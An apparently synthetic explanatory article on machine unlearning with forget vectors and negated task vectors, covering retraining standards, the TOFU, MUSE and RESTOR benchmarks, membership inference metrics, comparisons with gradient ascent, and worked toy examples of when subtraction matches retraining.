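# Forget vectors in weight space: subtracting a data set's influence from a trained model

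## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model after training. One method uses a forget vector, which estimates how far the unwanted data shifted each of the model's learned numerical weights. An engineer subtracts this vector from the weights, hoping to get close to the model that training without the data would have produced. Retraining from the start without the data would certainly produce that model, but for a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, retraining costs far too much to repeat for every removal request.

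### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them. During training, a program runs the network on examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs get worse) and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. Afterwards, anyone with the parameters can run the network without the training examples.

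Deleting a file from the training archive does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which training places as close as it can, in squared distance, to the numbers 2, 4 and 12. The best value is their average, 6. If the 12 is then deleted from the archive, θ is still 6, whereas training on 2 and 4 alone would have given 3. With one parameter, the correction is simple arithmetic. In a network, each example changes many parameters at once, and every later update starts from the values left by earlier ones. The example's influence is therefore not stored in any single place, and no known formula gives the corrected values without training again.

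Individuals, copyright holders and developers may all want data removed from a trained model. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, for instance after they withdraw consent. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, attributes much of the interest in the subject to such laws. Among copyright holders, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Developers may have their own reasons to remove data, because text from the web can contain falsehoods, instructions for making weapons, or the test questions they later use to evaluate the model, and they may discover this only after training.

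### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence must be removed. The retain set is the rest of the training data, or a sample of it. Running the same training procedure on only the retain set produces the retrained model, which is the standard for judging every removal method. Let θ_D be the parameters of the model trained on all the data and θ_R those of the retrained model.

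It helps to picture a weight space in which each point is one full setting of the parameters. Two models with the same architecture are two points in it, and the difference between them is a vector with one entry per parameter. The difference that matters here is the ideal offset:

θ_D − θ_R

Subtracting the difference θ_D − θ_R from θ_D gives θ_R exactly, by definition. In the toy model above, the difference is 6 − 3 = 3. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, measure both models as changes from common initial weights θ_0, which cancel in the difference: (θ_D − θ_0) − (θ_R − θ_0) = θ_D − θ_R.

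Computing the ideal offset requires θ_R, and anyone who already has θ_R doesn't need the offset. A forget vector, v_f, estimates the offset without θ_R and with less computation. The edited model is θ_D − α·v_f, where the engineer chooses the scalar α. A good choice of α can correct an error in the length of v_f but not in its direction.

The target is itself slightly blurred. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds end at different weights, so θ_R is really one draw from a distribution. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take over a definition from Neel and colleagues (2021) that allows for this. Let P_R be the distribution of weights that retraining yields, and P_U the distribution that an unlearning procedure yields. The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for any training data, any forget set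 and any set Z of parameter settings,

P_R(Z) ≤ e^ε · P_U(Z) + δ  and  P_U(Z) ≤ e^ε · P_R(Z) + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean that an observer who sees the final weights can hardly tell which procedure produced them. If both are zero, the two distributions are the same and the unlearning is exact, which guarantees that training without the forget set could have produced this model. Retraining meets that condition trivially, as do schemes that split the training data in advance so that a deletion affects only one part of the model. Forget vectors are a form of approximate unlearning, which covers edits that aim to come close to the retrained model without such a guarantee.

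Closeness in this sense is hard to prove for large networks. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, note that the algorithms with formal guarantees need too much computation to run on modern language models. Researchers therefore compare behaviour. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, define the goal as a model functionally equivalent to the retrained one, whatever its weights. This goal is weaker than closeness in weight space and more practical, since networks with quite different weights can give the same answers.

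When outputs are similar, the knowledge may be gone from the weights or only suppressed. Ren and colleagues classify methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression. They count vector subtraction as removal, but experiments may or may not confirm that it removes the knowledge. The term "forget vector" also has an unrelated meaning. In *Forget Vectors at Play* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024), it is a perturbation added to the model's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, while the weights stay unchanged.

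### Data-level and concept-level requests

A user who wants a company to delete her records from its model is making a data-level request. The model should behave as if it had never trained on those records, but it may keep whatever it would have learned from other people's data. A request is concept-level if, for example, a developer collects some dangerous answers and wants the model to lose the whole behaviour, so the forget set is only a sample of what the model should forget.

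Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have long used the word "unlearning" for both data-level and concept-level requests, and they define each by a different retrained model. They call the data-level request untraining, and its standard is a model trained without the forget set. They keep the word unlearning for the concept-level request, where the standard is a model trained without any example of the concept, including those missing from the forget set.

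They illustrate the difference between data-level and concept-level requests with a data set of simple shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. Many other circles remain in the training data, but few other stars. A model retrained without the forget set still classifies the two missing circles correctly, because it has learned from the remaining circles, but it misclassifies the missing star. A data-level request should produce this same result. After a successful concept-level request to forget "circle or star", the model fails on every circle and every star.

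So a model can fulfil a data-level request perfectly and go on answering questions about the forget set. How much should change depends on how far the model relied on the particular examples. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score by Feldman (2020) to make this precise:

mem(x) = Pr[model is right on x, trained with x] − Pr[model is right on x, trained without x]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, since a model will give that label only if it was trained on that example. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero. If a forget set contains only ordinary examples, the best response to a data-level request is to leave the model almost unchanged, while a concept-level request with the same forget set calls for a large change.

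A training example can also affect the model's predictions on other inputs, which is called cross-influence. Removing a well-memorised example with little cross-influence lowers accuracy only on that example. If the cross-influence is high, accuracy on other examples falls too, as it should, because the same drop would occur in a model retrained without the example. Lost accuracy outside the forget set is therefore a fault only to the extent that it exceeds the loss in the retrained model.

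Triantafillou and colleagues reject the older terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" as substitutes for their own because it is unsettled whether they describe the algorithm's input or its output. Defining each kind of request by a retrained model avoids this ambiguity. The two kinds coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept, as often happens in experiments with image classifiers. Tang and colleagues, for example, describe their requests as concept-level, but their main forget sets consist of all the training images of the chosen classes, so the same retrained model is the standard for both kinds of request. In practice, a developer can rarely list every instance of a dangerous behaviour, so the two standards usually differ.

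### Benchmarks for language models

Testing how close a model is to the retrained model requires having the retrained model. To avoid retraining from scratch, the benchmarks add the forget set late. Researchers take a finished language model and train it further on a small data set that includes the forget set, which gives θ_D. To get θ_R, they repeat only this last stage without the forget set. The results are therefore evidence about recent and concentrated training data. Removing the influence of a web page from somewhere in the original training data may be harder, and none of the three benchmarks below covers that case.

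*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a data set of 200 fictional authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. GPT-4 wrote the biographies from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. The authors are fictional so that a model can learn about them only from this data. The task has three versions, in which the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 percent of the data). The forget set includes every question about the chosen authors, so TOFU tests the removal of all the information about a person rather than a single fact.

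Maini and colleagues give the edited model two scores. One of them, model utility, combines three measures on each of three sets of questions, which cover the remaining fictional authors, real authors, and the world in general. It is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting numbers, which is low if any one of them is close to zero. Eight values of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

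The other axis is forget quality, which is based on a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author. The ratio divides the average probability that the model gives to five false answers by its probability for a paraphrase of the true one, with both adjusted for length. For example, one question is about Carmen Montenegro's genre. The true answer is historical fiction, and "romance" is one of the false ones. If the false answers average 0.3 and the true one gets 0.6, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that the model still favours the true answer. Maini and colleagues compute the ratios for the edited and the retrained model and compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. A value below 0.05 means that the two models are distinguishable, while a high value means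 that the test found no difference. The test has only 40 questions for 2 authors, against 400 for 20 authors, so a high p-value on the smallest task is weaker evidence of success than the same value on the largest.

Some measures on TOFU compare wording, and this can mislead. ROUGE, a common score for the overlap between a model's answer and a reference text, stays high if the model repeats the sentence and changes only the one word that carries the fact. Rezaei and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Past*, therefore have the language model GPT-4o judge each answer. It chooses which of several candidates the answer most resembles in meaning: the retrained model's answer, the true answer, or one of the false ones. Three scores follow:

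- The forget score is the share of questions about forgotten authors for which the judge does not choose the true answer.
- The recover score is the share of the same questions for which the judge chooses the retrained model's answer.
- The retain score is the share of questions about the remaining authors for which the judge chooses either the true answer or the retrained model's.

A model that refuses every question about the forgotten authors can do very well on the forget score and badly on the recover score. The recover score is more informative for a data-level request because it measures agreement with the retrained model, not just distance from the truth.

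MUSE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses real text. Its Books version has a model forget Harry Potter novels, and Lee and colleagues say the retain set consists of articles from a fan-written Harry Potter encyclopedia. They are combined deliberately, because a publisher may want the novels removed from a model while general knowledge about the series, from other sources, should remain. Rezaei and colleagues describe the task as forgetting 4 of 29 books, but the 29 appears to count documents, since the retain set is made of articles and a copy of the data on Hugging Face, chan030609's *MUSE-Books-2*, has 29 rows in its training part.

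Because the encyclopedia covers the same stories, a retrained model can still answer some questions about the novels. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it scored 28.9 on such questions, against 59.4 for the model trained on the books, so unlearning should not aim for a score of zero. The benchmark has six criteria. Verbatim memorisation measures how closely the model continues a passage from the novels when given its opening words. Knowledge memorisation uses questions and answers, and the same measure on the retain set tests utility. A privacy criterion uses membership inference, explained below. The last two criteria cover larger forget sets and several requests in a row. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei and colleagues add extraction strength, which is based on the shortest opening from which the model reproduces the rest of a passage exactly.

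The third benchmark, *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024), trains false facts into a model and then tests whether the true ones come back after unlearning. The researchers collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people from Wikidata and replaced a subset with plausible falsehoods, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each built around five false facts about one person, in some versions with correct statements about unrelated subjects mixed in. Training on these passages lowers the model's accuracy on the original facts. The unlearning method receives the damaged model and the false passages, but no list of correct answers.

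Rezaei and colleagues measure what the model has recovered by asking it for each fact three times, after five worked examples of the same kind of question, and having GPT-3.5 judge whether most of the answers are acceptable. A method gets no credit for making the model silent or confused about Mandela. The model must again give the correct answer, as it would if it had never been trained on the false passages. RESTOR also has an unusually simple ideal offset. The retrained model is the clean model from before training on those passages, so θ_D − θ_R is the entire change made in the last stage of training.

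### The tug-of-war score for image classifiers

An image classifier gives one label per picture, so accuracy is easy to measure. The difficulty is to combine accuracy on the forget set, on the retain set and on unseen test images into one figure. Tang and colleagues use the tug-of-war score, which they take from Zhao and colleagues (2024):

ToW = (1 − Δ_forget) × (1 − Δ_retain) × (1 − Δ_test)

Each Δ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the edited and the retrained model. The score is 1 if all three accuracies match, and it falls if the edited model is either more or less accurate than the retrained one on any set. One of their experiments tried to make ResNet-50, a standard image network, forget ten classes of dogs and cats from the Tiny ImageNet collection by subtracting a vector obtained from further training on the forget set.

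| Images | Edited model | Retrained model | 1 − Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 0.26% | 0.00% | 0.9974 |
| Retain set | 89.70% | 99.98% | 0.8972 |
| Test set | 62.57% | 74.46% | 0.8811 |

The product is 0.9974 × 0.8972 × 0.8811 = 0.7885. The forgetting is almost perfect, and nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from worse performance on images that the model should still recognise.

In this experiment, the retrained model's training data had no images labelled dog or cat, so an accuracy of zero on the forget set is correct. If the forget set were instead a few random images from every class, the retrained model would still classify most of them correctly, and an edit that drove accuracy to zero would score poorly. The score compares only overall accuracy, so it can't distinguish between two models that are equally accurate but misclassify different images.

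### Membership inference

Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether an outsider could find out that the data was used in training. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical model, where learning that a patient's record was in the training data may be enough to link the patient to the disease, even if the model never reproduces any of the record.

Membership inference is a test for this kind of leak. In its simplest form, an attacker computes the model's loss on a text and guesses that the text was in the training data if the loss is low. To score the attack on an edited model, researchers mix the forget set with similar texts that were not used in training. They usually report the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random text from the forget set as more likely to be training data than a random text from the other group. An AUC of 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance.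 The attack scores near 1 on a model that has memorised its training data. On the retrained model it scores around 0.5, sometimes slightly above or below because the two groups of texts may differ for reasons unrelated to training.

An edited model that scores well above the retrained one still retains traces of the data, but a score well below is also a fault. At an AUC of 0.1, a text from the forget set looks less like training data than an unseen text nine times out of ten, which would not happen if the model had never been trained on the forget set. The edit has in effect marked the data it was supposed to erase. An attacker who reverses the rule and picks out texts with an abnormally high loss is as successful as with an AUC of 0.9.

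Lee and colleagues call the two faults under-unlearning and over-unlearning, and capture both in one number:

PrivLeak = (AUC_edited − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

The PrivLeak formula uses an inverted AUC, so a fully detectable forget set scores near 0 instead of 1. A negative PrivLeak means traces of the forget set remain, and a positive one means the edit went too far. If the retrained model scores 0.5, an edited model that scores 0.2 has a PrivLeak of −60 percent, and one that scores 0.8 has +60 percent. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5 and +5 percent. Tang and colleagues similarly report the gap in attack accuracy between edited and retrained image classifiers.

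A good result shows only that one attack failed, and a stronger one might succeed. For concept-level requests, the test may not show whether the concept was removed. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a model that passes the test on every example in the forget set but still has the dangerous behaviour, because it learned the behaviour from examples outside that set.

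## Fine-tuning on the forget set and subtracting the change

The simplest way to estimate a forget vector is to train the finished model a little further on the forget set, which is called fine-tuning, and subtract its original weights from its new ones. The difference is a task vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) showed in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* that adding a task vector to a model can give it a skill and that subtracting one can weaken a skill. The later methods start from the subtracted version, called the negated task vector.

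### The procedure

1. Copy the trained model θ_D.
2. Fine-tune the copy on the forget set with the ordinary training loss, which gives parameters θ_F.
3. Take the difference v_f = θ_F − θ_D.
4. Compute θ_D − α·v_f for several values of α and test each result on validation data, which should include material to be forgotten and material to be kept.
5. Keep the edited model with the best α and delete the copy.

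Only the second step involves training. Testing another value of α takes one subtraction and one evaluation, so an engineer can easily try twenty. For image models, Ilharco and colleagues chose the α that most reduced accuracy on the unwanted task while the model kept at least 95 percent of its accuracy on a control task. This rule needs no retrained model, but it sets α by how much damage the engineer will accept, so the subtraction may remove much less of the data's influence than retraining would, or more.

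A single α also scales the changes to billions of parameters by the same factor. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each parameter its own scale. On TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, this helped only a little when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 1 percent of the data, but it helped more on harder tasks.

### Why train towards the data first

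It may seem odd to teach a model more of what it should forget. The direct alternative is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards and moves the parameters so that the loss on the forget set rises. For a single step, the two methods are the same. Let g be the gradient of the forget-set loss at θ_D, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the length of a step. One step of fine-tuning gives

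θ_F = θ_D − η·g,  so  v_f = −η·g.

Subtracting the vector then gives

θ_D − α·v_f = θ_D + αη·g,

which is one step of gradient ascent with learning rate αη. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) and *Model Merging* (2026) extend this to longer training. After one epoch of gradient descent (a single step computed on the whole data set), the task vector is exactly the gradient times −η. Over more epochs this holds only approximately, with an error of order η².

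The toy model from the previous section shows how the methods differ. Its single parameter θ is 6 after training and 3 after retraining without the data point 12. The forget-set loss is ½(θ − 12)², and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Steps | Fine-tuned copy | Subtraction, α = 1 | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.60 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 7.14 | 4.86 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 9.91 | 2.09 | −3.56 |
| 50 | 11.97 | 0.03 | −692 |

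The fine-tuned copy converges to 12, so the vector never grows longer than 6. Gradient ascent has no such limit, and its steps keep getting longer because the slope steepens with distance from 12. After 50 fine-tuning steps, subtraction with α = 0.5 would give 3.02, almost exactly the retrained value. With many parameters, the vector's direction must also be right, and the next section gives the conditions for this.

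The same divergence appears in the general case. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. For K steps on the whole forget set, to second order in η:

subtraction: θ_D + αηK·g − ½αη²K(K−1)·Hg

gradient ascent at rate αη: θ_D + αηK·g + ½α²η²K(K−1)·Hg

Subtraction and gradient ascent have the same terms in g, but their terms in Hg have opposite signs. Where the loss curves upwards, this correction reduces the change made by subtraction and increases the change made by gradient ascent. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) contains a similar expansion for training on a sequence of small batches. That expansion implies that a lower learning rate in the second step of the procedure can't replace α, because multiplying the finished vector by α multiplies the correction by α, whereas multiplying the learning rate by α multiplies it by α².

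Language models and classifiers use a loss of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word or label. This loss cannot go below zero, but it has no upper limit. In a simple classifier with input x, the gradient for the correct label's weights is (1 − p)·x in size. Fine-tuning pushes p towards 1, so the factor 1 − p shrinks and the updates get smaller. Gradient ascent pushes p towards 0, where the factor is close to 1, so the updates stay large even after the model has forgotten the example. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives this analysis and calls the outcome "catastrophic collapse". The model's general usefulness quickly falls to zero, and forget quality improves only briefly before it falls too.

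Subtracting with a large enough α will ruin any model. But the candidate models all lie on one straight line in weight space, and the engineer chooses among them after training has ended. With gradient ascent, the engineer has to stop the run in time, and Tang and colleagues warn that a single extra epoch can take the model from too little forgetting to collapse.

It is less clear how much the directions differ in practice. In the vision experiments of *Model Merging*, the first epoch's gradient dominated the whole fine-tuning path in both length and direction. If this carries over to forget sets, a negated task vector is close to one long step of gradient ascent in a direction fixed at the start, and most of its advantage comes from never recomputing the gradient on a model that ascent has already damaged.

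### Toxic text and image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They fine-tuned it on comments rated above 0.8 for toxicity in Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. They then sampled 1,000 texts from each model and rated them with an automatic classifier. To check general ability, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better.

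| Model | Toxic texts | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Subtracting the task vector cut toxic texts to a sixth and raised perplexity by half a point. It did better on both measures than fine-tuning on polite comments, the more obvious remedy. A random vector with the same length in each layer as the task vector changed nothing, so the effect came from the task vector's direction. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic texts but raised perplexity above ten billion, which means the model could no longer predict English at all.

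The image experiments used OpenAI's CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. Ilharco and colleagues took eight tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. They computed a vector for each task, subtracted it from the original CLIP, and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as a control. In the largest of three CLIP models, average accuracy on the unwanted task fell from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5 to 72.9. A random vector of equal length reduced ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but lowered accuracy on the unwanted task only to 60.9 percent. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the unwanted task to 3.9 percent and on ImageNet to 16.3. Subtraction had less effect in the smallest model, where accuracy on the unwanted task fell from 48.3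 to 24.0 percent.

These experiments removed behaviours that the models had learned from huge collections of web data. GPT-2 had learned to produce toxic text, and CLIP had learned to recognise cars. The comments and pictures used for fine-tuning were only samples of what the models should lose, as in a concept-level request. Ilharco and colleagues had no models trained without toxic text or without cars to compare with the edited ones. An accuracy of 19 percent shows that CLIP got much worse at the task, but a CLIP trained without the relevant pictures might have scored higher or lower.

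### Negating an adapter

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing the weights and training two thin matrices, A and B, alongside a chosen weight matrix. The layer's output for an input x changes from h to h + BAx. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, while A and B at rank 16 have 128,000 in total. The trained pair is called an adapter and serves as the task vector.

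Flipping the sign of every number in the adapter, as one would with an ordinary task vector, leaves its effect unchanged because (−B)(−A) = BA. In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore flip the sign of B but not A, which negates the adapter's effect on the layer's output. They also apply this reasoning to (IA)³, an even smaller adapter that multiplies a layer's internal values by a trained vector l. An entry of 1 has no effect, so the opposite of l is 2 − l. For example, an entry of 1.3, which amplifies a value by 30 percent, becomes 0.7.

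Zhang and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with two adapters, LoRA and (IA)³. The original model produced 58 toxic sentences in 1,000. Subtracting a full task vector reduced this to 20, negating (IA)³ to 9, and negating LoRA to 1. Negating LoRA also raised perplexity the least, from 16.44 to 16.67, compared with 16.94 for the full vector. Before negation, however, training on toxic comments had made only 34 percent of the LoRA model's output toxic, compared with 50 percent for full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that adapters disturb fewer unrelated abilities because they change far fewer parameters.

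Their second experiment more closely resembles data removal because it starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned. They took Alpaca-LoRA, a version of the language model LLaMA with an adapter trained to follow instructions, trained the adapter further on 26,792 toxic examples, and subtracted 0.4 times the resulting change. On 100 toxic instructions, the share of toxic answers fell from 20 to 6 percent. GPT-4's helpfulness ratings changed slightly, rising from 6.85 to 7.13 on those instructions and falling from 7.87 to 7.63 on ordinary ones.

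*MAAT* (2026) describes a multi-phase unlearning method that still uses adapter negation. One phase scores the rank dimensions of each B matrix by their relevance to the forget set and subtracts only the top half. A later phase repairs damage to the model's performance on the retain set.

### The first tests on data removal

In 2024, two groups tried task vectors on text the model was known to have trained on. The earlier paper, *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, is about passages that language models have memorised. It tests plain task arithmetic and a variant built on a model that had first undergone a selective form of gradient ascent. In a test with 16 passages, selective gradient ascent alone left the fewest passages extractable. The two task-vector methods came next, and ordinary gradient ascent did poorly.

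Two months later, Lee and colleagues included the method in MUSE, where they could compare the result with a retrained model. They trained a copy of the model on the forget set for ten more epochs, until it overfitted, and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. They tested the method on the Harry Potter novels and on BBC news articles published after August 2023. For the news articles, they started from LLaMA-2 7B because it was released before the articles were published.

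| Measure | Trained model | Negated task vector | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: verbatim memorisation | 58.4 | 57.2 | 20.8 |
| News: questions on forget set | 63.9 | 66.2 | 33.1 |
| News: questions on retain set | 55.2 | 55.8 | 55.0 |
| News: PrivLeak | −99.8% | −99.8% | 0% |
| Books: verbatim memorisation | 99.8 | 99.7 | 14.3 |
| Books: questions on forget set | 59.4 | 52.4 | 28.9 |
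| Books: questions on retain set | 66.9 | 64.7 | 74.5 |
| Books: PrivLeak | −57.5% | −57.5% | 0% |

The edited model is hardly distinguishable from the unedited one. The largest change is a seven-point drop on questions about the novels, where the 95 percent confidence intervals still overlap (45.0 to 59.7 after the edit, 52.7 to 66.0 before). In their introduction, Lee and colleagues call task vectors "especially effective" at removing memorised material, but their own results contradict this. Gradient ascent, by contrast, removed too much. After one epoch, the model scored zero on verbatim memorisation and on both sets of questions, including those it should still have answered.

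The choice of scale makes the result harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues chose α by comparing the edited and retrained models' scores on the retain set. They list α = 512 for both tests, but their formula subtracts the vector unscaled. If they did multiply the vector by 512, ten epochs of training must have barely moved the weights, because scaling an ordinary fine-tuning difference by that much would wreck a model. Either way, the result is now mainly of historical interest, because Tang and colleagues and others have since run the negated task vector as a baseline under their own settings. Later sections give those scores beside those of the newer methods.

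### Two explanations for weak results

One explanation is that a model which has already learned the data gains little from seeing it again. In the formula above, each example contributes to the vector in proportion to 1 − p, and for a memorised text p is close to 1 at almost every word. *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* raises this difficulty, since the data people want removed tends to be data the model has memorised. A larger α can lengthen a short vector, but it can't supply information that was missing from the training signal. Rezaei and colleagues hypothesise that the remaining signal is also mixed with knowledge the model already has, which makes the vector a noisy and biased estimate. They instead compute their vector from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the data.

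This explanation accounts for the contrast with the original experiments. GPT-2 wrote toxic text 4.8 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 57 percent afterwards, so it had a lot left to learn, which the vector captured. In MUSE, the model could already recite the novels almost perfectly. The news test fits the explanation less well, because a verbatim score of 58.4 left room for further memorisation, yet subtraction had no more effect there than on the novels.

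Another explanation is that the vector contains more than the target behaviour. Fine-tuning on toxic comments teaches a model toxicity, but also short sentences, informal grammar and other habits of comment sections. Subtracting the vector removes some of each. Because α scales the whole vector, the engineer may have to stop increasing it before the toxicity is gone, to limit harm to other abilities. For adapters on LLaMA-7B, *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) proposes extracting the part of the adapter responsible for untruthful or toxic output and subtracting only that part.

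*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) provides more direct evidence from an experiment on Llama-2-7B. Plain subtraction did not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers compared the toxic vector with those of seven unrelated models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and removed the component they shared. Subtracting the remainder lowered toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks. The shared component therefore seems to have been the obstacle here. It can't be the main problem in MUSE, where subtraction did little damage but also had little other effect.

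Overlap can also be specific to the subject matter. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter novel, and the model also became worse at reproducing the second. Its performance on *Pride and Prejudice*, whose vector had a similarity of only 0.239 to that of the first novel, fell less. The pattern was the same with LoRA. This spillover might be welcome if the goal is to remove the whole series, but if the request covers only the first book, much of it may be damage, since a model retrained without that book would still have learned from the second.

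## When subtraction gives the same result as retraining

Subtraction gives exactly the retrained model only if the forget vector has the right direction, and nobody knows that direction in a large network. In a model with one or two parameters, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand and shows what the direction depends on. The two examples below use invented numbers.

### An example with one parameter

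Suppose training chooses a single parameter to minimize the sum of its squared distances to the numbers 2, 2, 2 and 10. The best value is their average, so θ_D = 4. The forget set contains only the 10. Retraining on the three 2s gives θ_R = 2, so the ideal offset is 4 − 2 = 2.

An engineer could fine-tune the final model on the 10 until it converges. The parameter moves from 4 to 10, so v_f = 6, and α = 1/3 gives 4 − 6/3 = 2, the retrained value. The engineer could also start from a clean checkpoint, a saved state from before the model saw the forget set. If the parameter had settled at 2 at that checkpoint, v_f = 10 − 2 = 8, and α = 1/4 gives 4 − 8/4 = 2, which is again the retrained value.

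In this example, α depends on the forget set's share of the data, p. The clean-checkpoint vector needs α = p. The final-model vector is shorter, because training has already moved the parameter partway towards the forget set, so it needs α = p/(1 − p). Fine-tuning can also stop early, since a vector half as long needs twice the α. With one parameter, a vector can point only up or down, so subtracting any vector with the right sign gives the exact result for some α.

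### An example with two parameters

Now let the model have two parameters, x and y, with these losses:

retain loss: ½(9x² + y²)

forget loss: ½((x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)

The retain loss is lowest at (0, 0), so θ_R = (0, 0). The curvature of this loss, the rate at which its slope changes, is 9 along x and 1 along y, so the retain set constrains x much more strongly than y. The forget loss is lowest at (1, 1) and has a curvature of 1 in both directions.

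Training on all the data minimises the sum of the two losses. The slope of this sum is zero where 10x = 1 and 2y = 1, so θ_D = (0.1, 0.5). The forget set pulls both parameters towards 1, but the retain set keeps x almost in place and lets y move halfway.

The ideal offset is therefore (0.1, 0.5). Fine-tuning the final model on the forget set ends at (1, 1) and gives the vector (0.9, 0.5). Fine-tuning from a clean checkpoint at (0, 0) gives the vector (1, 1). No multiple of either vector equals the ideal offset. The table shows how far each vector can lower the retain loss at the best α.

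| Edit | α | Result | Excess retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.10, 0.50) | 0.170 |
| Subtract the final-model vector | 0.141 | (−0.03, 0.43) | 0.095 |
| Subtract the clean-checkpoint vector | 0.140 | (−0.04, 0.36) | 0.072 |
| Retrain | – | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both vectors are too long in x relative to y, so subtraction pushes x past its correct value before y has moved far. The steep retain loss in x then prevents further progress. The clean-checkpoint vector does better because its direction is closer to the correct one. The next section covers the evidence on clean checkpoints in language models.

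Choosing α to match the retrained model's forget loss of 1 gives a worse result. With the clean-checkpoint vector, this takes α = 0.28 and leaves the excess retain loss unchanged at 0.17. With the final-model vector, it takes α = 0.37 and raises the excess to 0.30. Both edited models would still match the retrained one perfectly in a test on the forget set alone.

### The exact correction

For quadratic losses like these, a formula gives the retrained model exactly. Let g be the gradient of the forget loss at θ_D, and let H_r be the Hessian of the retain loss, which holds its curvature in every direction. At θ_D the gradient of the total loss is zero, so the gradient of the retain loss there is −g. Because the retain loss is quadratic with its minimum at θ_R, its gradient at θ_D is also H_r(θ_D − θ_R). Setting the two expressions equal gives

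θ_R = θ_D + H_r⁻¹·g.

In the example, g = (0.1 − 1, 0.5 − 1) = (−0.9, −0.5). Multiplying by H_r⁻¹ divides the first entry by 9 and the second by 1, which gives (−0.1, −0.5). Adding this to (0.1, 0.5) gives (0, 0), as expected.

The ideal forget vector is therefore −H_r⁻¹·g. The task vector that is negated in practice differs from this. Fine-tuning the final model to convergence produces −H_f⁻¹·g, which uses the curvature of the wrong data set because H_f is the Hessian of the forget loss. A single fine-tuning step with learning rate η produces −η·g, which includes no curvature.

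Subtraction can match retraining exactly if H_r = c·H_f for some number c, which means the retain loss has the same shape as the forget loss and is c times as steep. The match occurs at α = 1/c for the final-model vector and at α = 1/(1 + c) for the clean-checkpoint vector. In the one-parameter example, c is 3 because there are three numbers to keep and one to forget. In linear regression, curvature depends on the inputs and not on the answers, so the condition holds when both sets contain the same mix of inputs.

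If the shapes differ, each direction needs its own scale. For a clean checkpoint at θ_R, the ideal offset is (H_r + H_f)⁻¹·H_f·v_f. In the two-parameter example, this multiplies the first entry of (1, 1) by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. Methods that solve for the forget vector layer by layer shrink each direction separately for a similar reason.

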